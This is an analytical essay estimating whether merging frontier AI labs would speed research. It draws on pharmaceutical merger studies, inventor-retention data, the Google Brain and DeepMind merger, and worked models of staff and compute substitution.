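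One organization can protect rival approaches, at least when it fears losing a war and can fund nearly all of them. The Manhattan Project's rival methods also benefited from having largely separate teams. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley worked on electromagnetic separation and a group at Columbia University worked on gaseous diffusion, so each method had its own leaders, whose reputations depended on it. The Air Force still funds competing designs in a similar way. Before choosing the F-22 fighter, it paid for full-scale prototypes from two competing contractors.

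A merged AI lab can protect rival approaches with few resources as long as small experiments can show whether an idea works. This matches Nelson's condition that prototypes should cost little compared with the finished system. Some methods prove their value only at large scale, though, so the lab has to choose how to divide its chips. Splitting them equally among three rival teams leaves each unable to run a larger experiment than before the merger, while giving one team all the chips leaves the lab with a single approach.

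A researcher whose idea loses that contest would also have fewer places to take it. Today someone can leave for another frontier lab or found one, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Trammell notes, however, that some growth models imply technology would develop much faster if researchers were never tempted to leave and compete with their employer. If every frontier lab merged, researchers who left would have to go to a startup with far fewer chips.

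How often managers reconsider a project may matter as much as how many labs there are. OpenAI's research leaders rank their projects every month or two. Suppose an unpopular project is reviewed every two months and has a 95% chance of surviving each review. Its chance of lasting two years is 54%. If three companies each start such a project and decide independently, the chance that at least one project lasts two years is 90%. A merged lab with only one such project could also reach 90% by reviewing it once a year, if the yearly review was no harsher than each two-monthly one. The lab would have to leave the project alone between reviews, even when another team urgently wanted the chips.

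## What happened when research organizations merged

Economists have studied research after mergers most closely in the drug industry, where companies spend heavily on research, merge often and record their discoveries in patents. Merged drug companies have usually produced fewer patents than before. But they have also cut research budgets and closed laboratories. A merged AI lab might not do this, so its research output would probably fall less.

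### Drug companies

*Mergers and innovation in big pharma* (Ornaghi, 2009) compared large drug companies that merged between 1988 and 2004 with others that did not, and found that the merged companies did worse. An earlier version, *Mergers and Innovation*, gives yearly figures for 27 mergers. In the year of the merger and each of the next three, research spending grew 4 to 8 percentage points less than at the other companies, which adds up to about 20% less spending by the end. The figures for patents vary more from year to year but add up to a drop of about 42%.

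Later summaries of the published study report smaller drops in patents. *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi) reports a drop of 10% to 20% over three years, and *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023) reports a drop of more than 25%.

*How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) compares merging drug companies in Europe, and their rivals, with similar companies unaffected by mergers. It covers 65 mergers between 1991 and 2007. Haucap and Stiebale report that patents fell within four years by more than 40% at the merged companies and by 25% at their rivals. Ornaghi and Cassi describe the same study as finding a 30% drop in patents at the merged companies and a cut of around 20% in research spending. The drop in patents came mainly in fields where both merging companies already held patents.

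Rivals also cut their research spending by more than 20%, according to the two economists, as quoted in Fierce Pharma's *It's official, pharma mergers hurt innovation and not only for dealmakers*. One explanation is that companies give up on a race when they expect a stronger competitor to win. Ornaghi found some support for this. After a merger, other companies' patents received fewer new citations if both merging companies had cited them, which suggests that competitors were leaving the fields where both worked.

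If AI labs reacted this way, merging three of them would slow the others too. But AI labs have less reason to do so. The first company to patent a drug can stop others from selling it for years, whereas several AI labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's and could sell them.

Drug companies also tend to merge when they are already in trouble, for example because patents on their best-selling drugs are about to expire, so their research might have shrunk anyway. A 2004 study by Patricia Danzon and colleagues, which Ornaghi discusses, found that large drug companies that merged changed their research spending about as much as similar companies that didn't merge. Ornaghi replies that before the mergers, the merging companies in his sample spent as large a share of revenue on research as the non-merging companies and got about as many patents for that spending.

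Evidence from other industries is more mixed. A 2021 study by Bennato and colleagues found that after the hard disk industry shrank from five manufacturers to three, research spending, patents and new products increased at some of them, with mixed results at others. Bena and Li (2014) found that mergers across a broad set of industries increased innovation, especially when the two companies worked on similar technology, which is the opposite of the result for drugs. Haucap and Stiebale review both studies and still conclude that mergers between competitors reduce innovation on average. They conclude that the reduction is largest in concentrated industries that depend on research, a description that also fits frontier AI.

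### Budget cuts and cancelled projects

After Glaxo bought Wellcome in the mid-1990s, it closed Wellcome's main British research site, where about 1,500 scientists and other staff worked. Pfizer closed large research operations in Michigan and Illinois after two acquisitions in the early 2000s. Ornaghi and Cassi (2026), in *Do pharmaceutical acquisitions undermine innovation by disrupting human capital*, give both as examples of mergers that broke up research teams.

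A merged lab that kept its whole staff and budget would avoid part of this loss. On the figures of a 30% drop in patents and a 20% cut in research spending, the cut explains a 20% drop if patents are proportional to spending, and the companies also got an eighth fewer patents per dollar. If output instead grows with the square root of spending, as it does when λ is 0.5, the cut explains a drop of only 11%, and the companies lost 22% of the remaining patents for other reasons. The calculation is rough because research spending includes clinical trials, which produce few patents. In the early version of Ornaghi's study, patents per dollar also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

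Patent counts can also fall without any loss of knowledge. Two rivals may each patent several variants of a compound to block the other, and they have no reason to do so after they merge. If both were working on the same problem, the merged company can cancel one of the projects and still make the discovery. Drug companies often dismiss the scientists whose projects they cancel, but a merged AI lab could move its researchers to a new problem.

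Some companies cancel projects to protect their own products. Colleen Cunningham and colleagues (2021) estimated that 5% to 7% of acquisitions in the drug industry were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer's only aim was to stop a competing drug. Since so few acquisitions fit this description, most of the decline in drug patents must have other causes. A merged AI lab with a profitable model might also have less interest in a new kind of model that would replace it.

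Ornaghi also found no sign that companies benefited from combining their knowledge. If they had, patents that built on earlier work from both partners should have been unusually influential, but later patents cited them no more than other patents.

In his early version, he concludes that mergers between companies with similar technology turned out worse. This result is weak because his equation has no separate term for merging. He sets technological similarity to zero for every company that did not merge, so if all mergers were equally harmful, the equation would still show a harmful effect of similarity. In the published version, he claims only that mergers between more similar companies had no better results.

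### Temporary and lasting losses

Records of individual inventors show more clearly what happens to people who keep their jobs. *The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms* (Kapoor and Lim, 2007) examined 54 acquisitions by American chip companies between 1991 and 1998. It compared the acquired inventors with inventors at similar companies that had stayed independent and with inventors who already worked for the buyer.

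The acquired inventors produced less than inventors at independent companies in all five years after the acquisition. They also produced less than the buyer's own inventors for the first two years, but matched them from the third. INSEAD Knowledge's *Buying companies for new competencies* attributes the temporary loss to reorganization, which disrupts work, especially for the acquired staff. It attributes the lasting loss to working for a large company, where employees have less control over their work and a smaller share in its success.

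Only the temporary loss clearly applies to a merger of frontier labs. A lab with 1,000 researchers is already large, and many of them have given up whatever independence a startup would give them. Kapoor and Lim found that acquired inventors did better when their company was large relative to the buyer, the two companies had similar routines, and their skills overlapped moderately. Three frontier labs would meet the first condition and perhaps the second, but their skills may overlap more than is ideal.

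Ornaghi and Cassi provide enough detail to trace the losses over time. They followed inventors through 513 drug company acquisitions between 1988 and 2015. They matched each acquired inventor with two others who had started patenting in the same year, had as many recent patents, and worked for companies of similar size that had not been acquired. The figures in the table are the five-year totals minus the totals for the first three years.

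| What the acquired inventor did | Patents in years 1–3, compared with matched inventors | Patents in years 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 30% fewer | 4% fewer |
| Stayed and worked with the buyer's inventors | 11% fewer | 19% more |
| Stayed but did not work with them | 61% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Left for another company | 72% fewer | 25% fewer |

On average, inventors who stayed had nearly caught up by the fourth and fifth years after the acquisition. Ornaghi and Cassi report smaller losses over the five years, 11% for inventors who stayed and about 30% for those who left. Their percentages are smaller because they divide the missing patents by an inventor's expected output over ten years, including the five before the acquisition. The figures for years 4 and 5 are based on only about one patent per inventor, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

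The second and third rows don't show that merging labs should put their people on joint projects as soon as possible, because the buyers' inventors chose partners who were already productive. The acquired inventors who went on to collaborate with them had averaged 4.6 patents in the five years before the acquisition, compared with 3.3 for the others. An inventor with ten new patents also has more chances to share one with a new colleague than an inventor with one, so productive people will appear in the second row even if collaboration does nothing for them. The same problem affects Li and Wang's *Inter-Firm Inventor Collaboration and Path-Breaking Innovation*, which reports that after mergers, teams drawn from both companies filed more path-breaking patents than teams from either company alone.

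*The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (Verginer, Parisi and colleagues, 2022) used a stricter comparison. It compared inventors at acquired companies with inventors at companies that were acquired later, so both groups worked for the kind of company that attracts buyers. The data cover 15,318 inventors and 1,375 acquisitions between 1990 and 2010. Patents, weighted by citations, fell by 35% after an acquisition.

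In the data, the loss was larger for inventors who stayed with the buyer, especially specialists in technology that only the acquired company used. Older inventors and people whose work matched the buyer's existing research lost less. In a merged AI lab, the specialists most at risk would be those who know the training software that the lab abandons.

Drug projects last years, while many AI experiments take days or weeks, so AI researchers might settle into new routines faster than chemists. But they would also lose more from a delay of the same length, because a lab that needed two years to recover would miss several generations of models.

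### Departures

People often leave new jobs quickly, so some turnover after an acquisition is normal. Kim (2024), in *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, therefore compared workers from acquired startups with regular hires at the same kind of employer. In the first year, 33% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience (Somers, *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here’s why*). The research used census data on 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million regular hires (Recruiting News Network, *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition*).

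The likely reason is that acquired workers, unlike regular hires, did not choose their new employer. Researchers in a merged lab would not have chosen theirs either, and some of them joined their present lab because they disliked one of the others. Anthropic's founders, for example, had left OpenAI.

Departures in the drug industry were also high. Ornaghi and Cassi estimate that an acquisition raised an inventor's chance of moving to another company by 12 to 19 percentage points, and the chance of giving up patenting altogether by 8 to 17 points. The top fifth of inventors are normally much less likely than others to stop patenting, but an acquisition removed that difference, so buyers lost strong inventors as well as weaker ones.

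These estimates have two limits. Someone who stops patenting may have retired or moved into management, where the company can still benefit from what they know. Patents also show where an inventor worked only on certain dates, so some of the people who moved may have left before the deal.

Verginer and colleagues estimate that acquisitions reduced inventor retention by 13.5% over five years. They suggest that inventors may leave because they have less autonomy, face a new hierarchy and uncertain career prospects, or disagree with the new managers about which ideas are promising. If 2,000 researchers from two labs joined a third and reacted like these inventors, about 270 more than usual would leave. The merged lab would lose their work, but the field would not if they joined another lab or started one. The colleagues they left behind could also produce less, since losing a close collaborator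 can reduce a scientist's output for years.

### Fewer employers

A merger can also weaken researchers' incentives by leaving them with fewer potential employers. *Monopolizing Minds* (He and Xue, 2025) studied about 3,300 mergers between American companies from 2005 to 2017, using census records for 21,500 inventors at the acquired companies and 109,000 at the buyers. It argues that people put more effort into developing skills and ideas when another employer might pay for them. If inventors have nowhere else to go, their company can pay them less, which gives them less reason to make that effort.

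To test this, He and Xue separated inventors by how much a merger reduced the competition to employ them. Some worked in fields where few companies hired people like them, and the merger removed one of those companies. At acquired companies, these inventors produced 0.13 fewer patents a year than colleagues whose job prospects had changed less, a drop of 20%. At the buyers, the drop was 15%. Five years after the merger, their earnings were down by 10% at acquired companies and 7% at buyers, and they were less likely to have moved to another company. Planned mergers that fell through had no similar effect, which makes it less likely that other problems in those fields caused the drop.

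Frontier AI researchers would be among the workers most exposed to concentration among employers. Economists usually measure this concentration by squaring each employer's share of the market and adding the results. For five equal labs, the total is 5 × 0.2², or 0.20. If three of them merge, it rises to 0.6² + 2 × 0.2², or 0.44, and if all five merge, it reaches 1.

How much less work the researchers would do is harder to predict. Many already have enough money to retire, and some work on AI because they think it is the most important problem in the world. Researchers can also threaten to leave to get things other than pay, such as chips for a project that managers would rather drop. A merger would reduce that bargaining power even for researchers who don't care about money.

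He and Xue also found that inventors became more productive after mergers between companies whose earlier inventions complemented but did not duplicate each other, especially at the acquired company. Across all the mergers, though, this gain was smaller than the loss from weaker competition for inventors. The gain is a point in favor of merging labs with different secrets, provided that several other labs remain.

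### Google Brain and DeepMind

The closest case in AI was a merger within Google. Google Brain was the company's own AI research group, based mainly in California, and DeepMind was a London lab it had bought in 2014. On April 20, 2023, Google combined them as Google DeepMind under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT relied on the transformer, which Brain had developed. ChatGPT had appeared five months earlier and had reportedly led Google's management to declare a "code red", according to The Next Web. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that one team backed by Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023). The announcement also gave safer and more responsible development as an aim (Google DeepMind, 2023).

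Before the merger, Brain and DeepMind built large language models separately. In 2022 Brain trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A few days before Brain described PaLM, DeepMind published its Chinchilla results, which showed that labs were making their models too large and training them on too little text. By DeepMind's rule of thumb, Brain would have used its computing power better by training a model about a quarter of the size on nearly four times as much text. Sharing an owner was evidently not enough to get this result to Brain in time, which is a good argument for putting the researchers under one management.

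SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023) reported that the new leadership team came from both groups and that a new scientific board oversaw the research. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became the company's chief scientist. The first joint project became Gemini, a series of models that could handle images and sound as well as text.

There were reasons to expect friction. The groups had competed for years, and DeepMind had tried until 2021 to get more independence from Google. Brain's researchers now worked under DeepMind's chief executive, so their position was closer to that of an acquired company's staff. Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known scientist at Brain, left within weeks, but he said he left so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Other labs were recruiting from both groups before and after the merger, so a list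 of departures would not show how many the merger caused.

Google announced the first Gemini models in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger, and released the largest of them two months later. OpenAI had released GPT-4, the model Google had to match, in March 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top of a widely used public ranking in March 2025, and after Gemini 3 came out that November, OpenAI's chief executive declared a "code red". A year later, Google still had one of the three strongest families of public models.

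This record rules out the most pessimistic prediction, that the overhead of merging two large labs would leave the combined lab unable to compete. It cannot show that the merger sped up research, because too much else changed. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its capital spending from about $32 billion in 2023 to more than $90 billion in 2025, much of it for data centers and chips. ChatGPT's success would have pushed Google to concentrate on language models even if the two groups had stayed separate. Google also moved more teams into Google DeepMind during 2024, so one cannot measure the effects of the original merger alone.

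Published papers would not settle the question either, because two months before the merger Google had told its AI researchers to hold back papers until the company had used the work in its products. A useful comparison would require internal records, such as how much computing power each group needed for a given result before and after April 2023.

Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind also lacked two of the main effects of a merger between companies. It pooled little computing power, because the two labs already had the same owner and access to the same kinds of chips. Researchers also kept most of their bargaining power, since those who disliked the change could still go to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

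### Other AI deals

Most recent deals have given a lab a new owner or moved a few dozen people. xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. Within two weeks of the SpaceX deal, two of xAI's founders announced they were leaving. Their departures may mean that a change of owner unsettles people, but neither deal brought in another frontier lab's research staff, so neither shows whether combined teams do better research.

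In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a company that made AI coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. A few days later another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. Google's deal split a working team, whereas a merger of whole labs could keep teams together.

A buyer may keep the person it most wants only briefly. In an earlier deal of this kind, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in August 2024 in a licensing deal with the chatbot company Character.AI that brought co-founder Noam Shazeer back to Google. He moved to OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years later.

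## Staff, computing power and a worked estimate for three labs

There has been no merger of frontier labs to study, so estimating the effect of one requires some idea of how much progress comes from staff and how much from computing power, and whether more staff can make up for a shortage of chips.

### How far researchers can replace chips

Researchers can save computing power by planning. A team with enough chips for ten experiments can spend an extra week choosing the ten most informative ones, or test an idea on a small model first. But some questions can only be answered by training a large model, and adding planners doesn't help with those.

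Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At zero, the two inputs work only in a fixed proportion, like taxis and drivers, and adding to one alone achieves nothing. Below 1, extra researchers help less and less, until the chips set a firm limit. At 1, each doubling of the staff multiplies research effort by the same factor, however few chips there are. Above 1, people replace chips easily. The usual formula is

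E = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is experiment compute, L is the number of researchers and γ is the weight of compute. At σ = 1 it becomes E = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from the labs' response to changing prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily a lab can replace people with chips, the more computing power per researcher it should buy in response. If the relative price halves, a σ of 2 implies that computing power per researcher quadruples, and a σ of zero implies that it doesn't change.

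From 27 yearly observations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make researchers and chips easy to exchange. But a new method has to work in the largest models, so a lab may need experiments close to that size, and not just computing power. They therefore repeated the estimate using the number of frontier-sized experiments each lab could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it used for training. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments can't replace each other at all.

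The two answers differ because computing power became cheaper while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. If the price of computing power halves and the largest training run grows fourfold, the price of a run that size doubles. Over the decade, labs spent a growing share of their research money on computing power rather than pay. If computing power is the relevant input, labs bought much more of it as its price fell, which suggests that it was replacing people. If the relevant input is frontier-sized experiments, labs kept buying them even as the price rose, which suggests that labs had no substitute for them.

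Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. That favors the frontier-experiment version, though this version also depends more on a weak assumption. No lab had published its research compute, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four labs in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab could run had never changed.

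The ratio of experiment compute to training compute is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. Experiments would then have used nine times as much compute as final training, rather than a third as much. OpenAI's accounts may class many experiments as training. An error that was the same every year would not affect the estimates of σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

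Other evidence suggests that useful experiments have not grown as fast as the largest training runs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power each one took to develop. Among the improvements that needed a lot of computing power, the amount required doubled every year. The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, and so has OpenAI's total computing power recently. A lab growing at that rate could run about twice as many of these large projects each year as the year before. However, Barnett's list covers only methods that two companies used in openly available models, so it may omit discoveries that required larger experiments at more secretive labs.

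Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress, or running the same experiment more cheaply with AI agents in place of people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice both. If they answered 19%, 19% and 41%, the 41% would imply a λ of 0.5, and the two equal answers would imply that staff and computing power matter equally.

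### What people in the field expect

For now, the best evidence is informed opinion. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800, none better than today's median, and only a week. AutomatedCorp, which represents a company staffed by AI, has a year and 200,000 workers who are as good as the best humans and think 50 times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week, and that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. They argue that anyone who expects SlowCorp to achieve almost nothing should also expect AutomatedCorp to progress very fast.

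A merger changes the number of researchers in a lab but not their speed or quality, so only the part of this comparison about numbers applies. To allow for crowding, Greenblatt and Lifland raise the number of workers to the power of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000, and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. With the 0.7 exponent, going from 1,000 researchers to 3,000 would be worth 2.2 times the labor. They didn't base these exponents on data, but chose them to make the two steps in their comparison about equal.

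Greenblatt and Lifland also discuss an objection that applies directly to a merger, which is that a lab that has already balanced its spending on people and chips might suffer badly from losing researchers but gain little from adding more. In the same way, a wheat farmer who loses nearly all the water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times as much water on the same land hardly helps. They doubt that this matters much, because the computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet in 2012 without either researchers or chips becoming useless.

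That history is less reassuring if labs need frontier-sized experiments, because those experiments used to be smaller. Labs also had twelve years to adapt their methods, whereas pooling staff but not chips would cut computing power per researcher by two-thirds at once. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, the cut would return a lab to the computing power per person it had one and a half to four years earlier, but with much larger models to experiment on.

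One can also estimate the effect of adding researchers by asking how much a lab would slow down without them. If research at a lab with 3,000 researchers would slow by a quarter after it lost 2,000 of them but kept all its chips, then adding 2,000 researchers to a lab of 1,000 with the same chips would speed up research by a third. Someone who works at a lab may find the slowdown easier to estimate than the speedup.

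In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about a much bigger change. It asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies who thought 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labor, while computing power grew as usual. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments already had to wait for chips.

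Their estimates can be converted to the scale of a merger. If the pace of progress is proportional to labor raised to some power, an estimate of 10 times the pace implies a power of 0.34, so tripling the staff would multiply the pace by 1.45. The table applies this conversion to each person's shortest forecast.

| Interviewee | Pace with 900 times the labor | Implied effect of tripling staff alone | Gain from better allocation of people and chips |
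|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.07 | 20% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.21 | About the same as removing all bugs (50% to 100%) |
| 3 | 20 times | 1.62 | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 1.45 | Little |
| 5 | 3 times | 1.19 | 5% |

The middle estimate is 1.21. It could be too low for a merger, because a limited supply of chips would hold back a 900-fold increase in labor much more than a threefold one. It could also be too high, because part of the imagined increase was in researchers' speed, and faster researchers don't duplicate one another's work. The sample was also very small, with only five people from the interviewers' own professional networks.

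The interviews also suggest that how much extra researchers help depends on the kind of work. Interviewees said that coding time usually limited small experiments, and that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for particular uses, needed talent more than chips. Extra researchers should therefore help most with these two kinds of work. Since 2024, however, AI agents have taken over much of the coding, so a shortage of programmers is now a weaker reason to merge.

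One interviewee doubted that 900 times the labor would produce 900 times as many projects, because the workers might "just create more work for each other", for example by needing their code reviewed.

### How much computing power a merger would pool

Berg and Ho calculated in July 2025 that consolidation would give the largest AI project four to five times as much computing power. The largest training runs were growing by about that factor every year, so Berg and Ho estimated a one-year gain from pooling. Their hypothetical project would also take over chips that no frontier lab was using.

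A merger of labs would pool less, since the five best-equipped labs together probably had less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. The AI divisions of Google and Meta had roughly 15% of the total between them, or 2.4 million H100-equivalents if 16 million were in operation. Adding the estimates for the other three labs gives about 5.8 million for all five. The last column of the table shows how long a lab whose computing power grows fourfold a year would take to reach the same size on its own.

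| Labs that merge | Computing power compared with OpenAI's alone | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6 times | 4 months |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 2.0 times | 6 months |
| All five | 3.4 times | 11 months |

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that worldwide capacity has grown more slowly, by 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, pooling all five labs' computing power would be worth about a year of growth, close to Berg and Ho's figure, although the multiple is smaller than theirs. If Google DeepMind had more computing power than OpenAI, which Epoch AI considers possible, merging all five would give the largest lab only about three times what it had.

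Anthropic quickly narrowed the gap with OpenAI during 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts its spending on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. OpenAI's president had said his company would spend $50 billion over the year, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. If spending is a fair guide to computing power, a merger of the two would now give OpenAI about 1.8 times the computing power it has alone, up from 1.6 times at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic may be paying unusually high prices for some of its chips, such as those it rents from xAI.

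For now, a lab can expand by renting or buying chips that other companies would have used, but this will become harder as the leading labs' share grows. In an example from Epoch AI, two labs start with a combined 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total, reaching 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. By then, merging would be one of the few quick ways for either lab to get much more computing power, so the case for pooling chips would be stronger.

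These totals include the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending lists $4.1 billion for research and training compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers. If the other labs split their compute spending in the same proportions, the multiples in the table would also hold for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computing power, and similar figures from other labs would replace much of this guesswork.

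### Three equal labs

This calculation uses round numbers for illustration and is not a forecast. Each of three labs has one unit of experiment compute, K, and one unit of researchers, L. Research effort is E = K^0.5 · L^0.5, so σ is 1 and the two inputs matter equally. Progress is proportional to E^λ, where λ is 0.5.

If the merged lab has all three research staffs but only one lab's chips, its effort is 1^0.5 · 3^0.5, or 1.73, and its rate of progress is 1.73^0.5, or 1.32, times that of one isolated lab. If it also has all the chips, its effort is 3 and the multiplier is 3^0.5, or 1.73, as before.

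If the labs already get half the value of one another's work, merging everything would speed up progress by the earlier multiplier of 1.22, so a year's progress would take a little under ten months.

| What the merged lab pools | Compared with | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | Loss of output that cancels the gain at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | One isolated lab | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.47 | 24% |
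| Staff and chips | One isolated lab | 1.55 | 1.73 | 2.16 | 42% |
| Staff and chips | Labs that get half the value of one another's work | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 18% |
| Staff and chips | Labs that get all of it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

The loss in the last column is 1 − 1/multiplier. If a lab would otherwise progress 1.22 times as fast, an 18% loss of output to coordination cancels the gain.

In this estimate, output grows with the square root of effort, so the 18% drop in output corresponds to losing a third of the lab's effort. This is the limit given earlier for labs that share half their findings.

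The loss in working hours could be even larger without cancelling the gain if coordination takes up researchers' time but leaves the experiment compute fully and sensibly used. Output then depends on the remaining time raised to the power of 0.25, so researchers would have to lose 56% of their working time, on top of what they already lose in separate labs, before the gain of 1.22 disappeared. An additional loss of 10% would lower it only to 1.19. Meetings alone are therefore unlikely to cancel the gain. Bad decisions could do so more easily, because running the wrong experiments wastes computing power as well as researchers' time.

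Pooling staff without chips looks much worse when measured across the whole field. If the other two labs' chips go to work outside AI research, total effort falls from 3 units to 1.73. If each lab had been getting half the value of the others' work, each would have been advancing as though it had 2 units, so the merger would slow progress by about 7%. The merger would speed progress only if each lab had been getting less than 37% of the value of the others' work.

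These results for pooling staff alone also depend on σ. The next table keeps λ at 0.5 and gives both inputs equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Progress with three times the staff and the same chips |
|---|---|
| 0: people cannot replace chips | 1.00 |
| 0.7: roughly the top of the margin of error for Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiment estimate | 1.27 |
| 1: the illustration | 1.32 |
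| 2.58: their estimate for raw computing power | 1.38 |

When people cannot replace chips at all, research effort equals whichever input is scarcer. The lab has three units of researchers and one of computing power, so its effort is still 1, and the 2,000 new people add nothing. This assumes the original lab had just enough researchers for its chips. If it had too few, newcomers would help until every chip was in use.

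At the other extreme, with people and chips perfectly interchangeable, the multiplier would be 1.41. If only staff triples, the result therefore depends a good deal on whether σ is near zero or near 1, but hardly at all on whether it is 1 or 2.58. If the merger triples both inputs, E triples for any value of σ.

The merged lab may gain less if labs need frontier-sized experiments. Suppose it uses its larger supply of chips to train a model three times as big. An experiment close to that size also needs three times as many chips, so the lab can run no more of them than before. Its research into better methods gains only from the extra staff, by a factor of 1.32 if σ is 1 and not at all if σ is zero. The bigger model may still be worth having, but the lab would have to keep its largest model at the old size to get the full factor of 1.73, and competition from rivals might make that hard.

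Equal weights for staff and chips probably overstate the contribution of staff. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab divides its research budget as efficiently as possible, each input's exponent in the formula equals its share of the spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 were $9.7 billion. Subtracting its spending on the two kinds of computing power leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else, so staff could have been at most 41% of research spending.

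With an exponent of one third for staff, tripling the researchers alone would raise the pace by a factor of 1.20, very close to the middle estimate from the interviews. Tripling the chips alone would raise it by a factor of 1.44. By these estimates, a lab that could have either its rivals' researchers or their data centers would gain more from the data centers. But the rule about spending shares can understate the value of researchers if labs would hire more top researchers at current pay but cannot find them.

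### Effects outside the formula

The multiplier of 1.22 is based on the assumption that a merged lab uses its resources about as well as three separate ones. A merged lab could do better, for example if a common plan prevented duplicated work. If this raised λ from 0.5 to 0.7, which is optimistic, the multiplier would rise to 1.33.

Better allocation of people and chips could add more. The two interviewees with the smallest numerical estimates expected improvements of 5% and 20%, which would raise 1.22 to 1.29 or 1.47. But they were imagining a company full of AI workers that could constantly monitor every experiment, and human managers would probably gain no more than half as much in their first year together. One interviewee thought labs already used their chips so carefully, especially for large experiments, that there was little left to gain. Another thought today's companies lose a lot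 because some teams do work of doubtful value and executives cannot keep up with the information they receive. But this person also suspected that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments, which labs run anyway.

Training one flagship model instead of three saves only a little compute. If each lab has one unit of research compute and spends 10% of it on final training runs, the three labs have 2.7 units left for experiments. A merged lab that trains one model of the old size has 2.9 units left, or 7% more. In the illustration, this speeds progress by less than 2%.

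Departures would lower the result. Experience in the drug industry suggests that about 270 more researchers than usual would leave, or 9% of the merged staff. If they were of average ability and gave up AI research, progress would slow by about 2%. The slowdown would be larger if the best researchers left first, and smaller if those who left continued their research at another lab.

Giving up independent approaches could reduce output much more, but the formula omits this effect because it models progress as a smooth flow rather than a few large discoveries. If unusual bets produced a fifth of all progress and the merged lab dropped half of them, output would fall by 10%, more than half of the 18% loss that would cancel the gain.

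Together, modest changes in these effects can change the conclusion. In an unfavorable case, researchers lose an extra fifth of their time, 9% of them leave the field, and the lab drops half of its unusual bets, which lowers the multiplier from 1.22 to 1.02. In a favorable case, λ is 0.7, allocation improves by 5%, and researchers lose only a tenth of their time, which raises the multiplier to 1.34. Neither case includes the disruption of the first few years.

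Both also assume that half the value of each lab's work already reaches the others, and this assumption matters as much as any of those effects. If only a quarter reached them, the basic multiplier would be 1.41 instead of 1.22, and the unfavorable case would still give a gain of 18%. If three quarters reached them, the basic multiplier would be 1.10, and the unfavorable case would make research about 9% slower than before the merger.
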